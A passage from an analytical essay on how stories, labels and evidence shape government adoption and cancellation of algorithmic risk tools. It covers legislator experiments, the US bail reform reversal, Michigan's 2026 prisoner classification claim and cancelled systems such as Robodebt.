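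The experiment also measured engagement rather than adoption. A legislator who clicks on a story about a wrongful arrest might later vote to ban facial recognition, vote to fund it, or never see a bill on the subject. The experiment shows that a story can get legislators' attention, which matters because they have little to spare, but it does not show that a story changes policy.

Adam Zelizer's experiment, described in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, measured an outcome closer to adoption. He briefed about 75 legislators in a southern state on real bills, choosing four of 16 at random for each legislator, and looked at whether the briefing changed their position. The Niskanen Center presents the work as an optimistic account of how lawmakers use information. The briefings were in person and on behalf of a caucus of fellow legislators, so they may have had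 more influence than an email from a stranger.

Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that narrative messages can undermine state legislators' support for early childcare policies. Although the study wasn't about AI, it is a reason not to treat the clicks in Schiff and Schiff's experiment as support for whatever remedy the story proposed.

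### What the label changes

The same points table can be called a statistical model, an algorithm or artificial intelligence. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) used two online experiments, mostly with British participants, to test whether such labels matter.

In the first study, 397 people each rated one of ten terms. They rated "artificial intelligence" as more capable than a "sophisticated statistical model". But when they compared the system with a human on 13 tasks, the label made no significant difference. On a scale where 3 means as good as a human, they rated machines at about 2.6 for predicting reoffending. That is more pessimistic than the evidence supports, since statistical models have predicted rearrest at least as well as untrained people.

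In the second experiment, 622 people read about a system or a human manager that either assigned maintenance work or evaluated employees from their calls with customers. Of all the machine labels, "sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings for trust and fairness when the task was evaluating employees, and the worst when it was assigning work. People still preferred the manager for evaluating employees. The labels did not affect answers to a longer questionnaire about fair procedure.

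The word "AI" may suggest a more capable system and still reduce trust in decisions about people, so an agency cannot count on it to win people over. *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems* (Chacon, Montecino and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which participants consistently preferred the term "algorithm" to "chatbot".

Describing a system's benefits has mixed effects. In a 2025 survey experiment, *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, people trusted government more when they read that AI handled routine tasks and brought tangible benefits than when they read that officials did all the work. But reading about AI reduced their sense of control.

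The story of the biased official can persuade people without any evidence about actual officials. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes a study of how people judge the risk of discrimination in public-sector hiring. Participants who first thought about the limits of human decisions saw AI more favourably, while those who considered AI first became more critical of human recruiters. In the university's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*, Florian Stoeckel, one of the researchers, suggests that people start to question whether a human is always the best choice once AI is a conceivable alternative.

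All these experiments measure what members of the public think after reading a short text. None involved an agency choosing a system. They make it plausible that wording affects public support, but officials also respond to budgets, lawsuits and their own staff.

### The reversal on bail

In American bail reform, prominent supporters of risk tools turned against them within about three years, so the case helps separate the influence of stories from that of evidence.

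In July 2017 Senators Kamala Harris, a Democrat, and Rand Paul, a Republican, introduced the Pretrial Integrity and Safety Act, which would have offered states grants to replace money bail with individual risk assessments. In this version of the objective machine story, the problem was money bail, which keeps poor defendants in jail while richer ones go home. The Arnold foundation had already paid for the PSA. The Pretrial Justice Institute, a reform group, graded states that year partly on how many of their residents lived in counties that used a risk assessment. The bill never passed, but California enacted a law in 2018 to replace money bail with risk assessment.

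By then the alliance was breaking up. In July 2018 more than 100 civil rights and community groups signed a statement against the tools, and a year later 27 researchers published a list of technical objections. In February 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute withdrew its support, saying that the tools were derived from data reflecting structural racism and that using them deepened the inequity. The bail industry had meanwhile forced a referendum, Proposition 25, on California's law, and about 56 per cent of voters rejected the law in November 2020.

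| Year | Politics | Press and research |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | – | *Machine Bias* |
| 2017 | Harris and Paul's bill | First version of the New York simulation |
| 2018 | Civil rights groups object; California passes its law | Stevenson's study of Kentucky |
| 2019 | – | Statement by 27 researchers |
| 2020 | Pretrial Justice Institute withdraws; Proposition 25 fails | First report on the Dane County trial |

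The press coverage cannot be the whole explanation, because *Machine Bias* appeared 14 months before the Harris and Paul bill. The coverage may have had a slow effect by giving opponents a vivid example and language for their objections. The institute's reasons in 2020 resembled the racist algorithm story, although they concerned biased data more than unequal error rates. But civil rights groups had long worried about biased policing and might have reached the same position without ProPublica.

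New evidence explains at most some of the change. Stevenson's study gave reformers good reason for doubt, since it found only a small and temporary rise in releases in Kentucky, a state that Harris and Paul had held up as an example. But the institute's main stated reason was racial inequity in the data, not weak effects. Much of the stronger research on how judges use scores came out after 2020. The New York simulation supported using models, since it suggested that one could reduce both jailing and racial disparities.

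Shifting coalitions probably explain the vote on California's Proposition 25 better than stories about AI do. The goal of ending money bail had united people who wanted far fewer defendants in jail with people who wanted judges to choose more carefully whom to jail. These aims conflicted once California had a specific law. Human Rights Watch opposed Proposition 25 because it feared that risk scores would keep people locked up, while bail companies opposed it because it would put them out of business. The ballot asked voters to decide on ending money bail and using risk tools in a single question, so the result does not show what Californians thought of the tools.

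The use of risk tools changed less than the politics around them. In December 2018 Congress passed the First Step Act with support from both parties, requiring a risk tool for federal prisoners. New Jersey and Kentucky kept the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), and California's Tuolumne County has a PSA matrix dated 2024. Illinois abolished money bail in September 2023 but still allows courts to use a risk tool. Its courts cannot detain anyone on the basis of a score alone, and defendants can challenge the tool's validity.

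### Michigan's 30 per cent

A claim about a model can grow as people repeat it, as a current example from Michigan shows. On 29 October 2026 the state's prison department announced a new system for assigning prisoners to security levels, which determine how freely they can move and what training they can take. WHMI's *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*, a radio station's report that reproduces the announcement, says the department expects to predict future violence about 30 per cent more accurately. The pilot began at selected men's prisons on 1 December. The department developed the system with Recidiviz, a technology non-profit that works with agencies in 19 states.

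In the Newsweek article *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, Cartwright (2026) points out that the announcement does not explain how the department calculated the figure. The announcement also leaves out what information the system uses, whether staff can override it and how the department will check for bias.

Without the calculation, "30 per cent more accurate" could mean very different things. Suppose 100 of 1,000 prisoners will be violent, and the existing system has an AUC of 0.65 and places 40 of those 100 in high security.

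| Possible meaning | Existing system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| AUC is 30% higher | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| AUC is 30% further above guessing (0.5) | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| It identifies 30% more of the violent prisoners | 40 of 100 | 52 of 100 |
| It misses 30% fewer of them | 60 missed | 42 missed |

An AUC of 0.85 would be well above those of the court tools in published reviews, while 0.70 would be ordinary.

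By 7 December one report had replaced the prediction claim with a claim about reducing violence. Daily Press' *State launches new prisoner classification system, goal to reduce inmate violence* (2026) gives the goal as reducing the risk of future violence by 30 per cent. Better prediction would normally have a much smaller effect. Suppose 100 prisoners would be violent without high security, and high security stops a quarter of those placed there from harming anyone. If 40 of the 100 are placed there, 10 are stopped and 90 are violent. If better prediction raises the 40 to 52, an increase of 30 per cent, 13 are stopped and 87 are violent, a fall of about 3 per cent. To reduce the number of violent prisoners by 30 per cent, from 90 to 63, high security would have to stop 37 of the 52.

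Newsweek mentions AI in its headline, but the department does not in its announcement. The department calls the tool "dynamic, objective" and based on historical data. Recidiviz's *Dynamic Classification*, a general product page, describes software that applies an agency's own scoring rules, updates a prisoner's level when their behaviour changes and records overrides. Recidiviz also offers to test whether an agency's scores predict violence and to suggest improvements. Michigan's system might therefore be a revised points table with faster updates, which could be useful but is not what most readers would expect "AI" to mean.

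Enthusiasm for AI does not seem necessary to explain why Michigan adopted it. The Michigan Department of Corrections' *MDOC launches Safe Prisons Initiative* (2026) traces the effort to improve classification to a 2023 plan. CBS News also reports that assaults on prison staff rose from 299 in 2024 to 355 in 2025, and assaults on prisoners from 481 to 527. The staff union had urged the department to do more to separate violent prisoners. There is no sign that the word "objective" caused the decision, though it may have helped to justify it.

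The plan to update classifications more often has some merit. Hakim Crampton of Citizens for Prison Reform told the Daily Press about a man who was refused parole because the prison still classed him as a gang member. A reassessment found that he had left the gang years earlier, and he was later released.

The department says it will test the tool before considering wider use. The test needs to compare prisons using the tool with similar prisons that don't, because violence often falls after an unusually bad year regardless of what prisons do. It also has to account for security conditions, because prisoners held in strict conditions have fewer chances to attack anyone and can look safer on record than they are. Intensive care similarly made pneumonia patients with asthma look low-risk.

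British officials have made a claim that is much easier to test than Michigan's figure, though harder to put in a headline. The Department for Work and Pensions compared its model for benefit advances with a random sample, so outsiders could at least see what it was comparing and ask whether the comparison was fair. The department also gave Parliament an estimate of the savings, which was small enough for critics to use against the model.

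### Why agencies cancel systems

If stories affect adoption, they should also affect which systems governments drop. *Automating Public Services* (2022), by the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University, examined 61 automated systems that public bodies in several countries had paused or cancelled. Common reasons, often combined, included doubts about whether the system worked, criticism from campaigners, critical journalism and legal action. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) studied 40 cases in which organisations abandoned an algorithm, and found a similar process that begins when somebody discovers a harm and publicises it.

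Studies of cancelled systems can show how cancellations happen, but not how much criticism contributes to them, because they leave out the systems that agencies kept. If journalists had criticised 30 of 50 cancelled systems and 60 of 100 similar systems that agencies kept, the rate would be 60 per cent in both groups, and criticism would have no association with cancellation. Courts still use COMPAS, which has probably had more bad press than any other risk tool.

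Even if cancelled systems were criticised more often than those that were kept, this would not prove that the criticism contributed to the cancellations. Journalists may choose the worst systems to investigate, and agencies might have dropped those anyway. To separate the effect of coverage from that of poor performance, researchers would need to compare systems that performed about equally well but received different amounts of coverage.

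The order of events can help show why a government stopped using a system. Australia continued Robodebt through years of complaints and adverse tribunal decisions. In November 2019, with a test case before the Federal Court, the government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone. About a week later, the court declared such a debt unlawful. The timing suggests that the prospect of losing in court mattered more than the complaints. In Amsterdam, the council representing welfare recipients objected to Smart Check before the pilot. The city went ahead anyway, but stopped after its own test produced biased results.

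But the project's manager in Amsterdam saw the test results and still wanted to continue, so the results alone did not settle the matter. Rutger Groot Wassink had to defend the model in a country where the childcare benefits affair had recently shown what biased fraud detection could lead to. The affair may have lowered the amount of bias he was willing to defend, although nobody can know what he would have decided without it.
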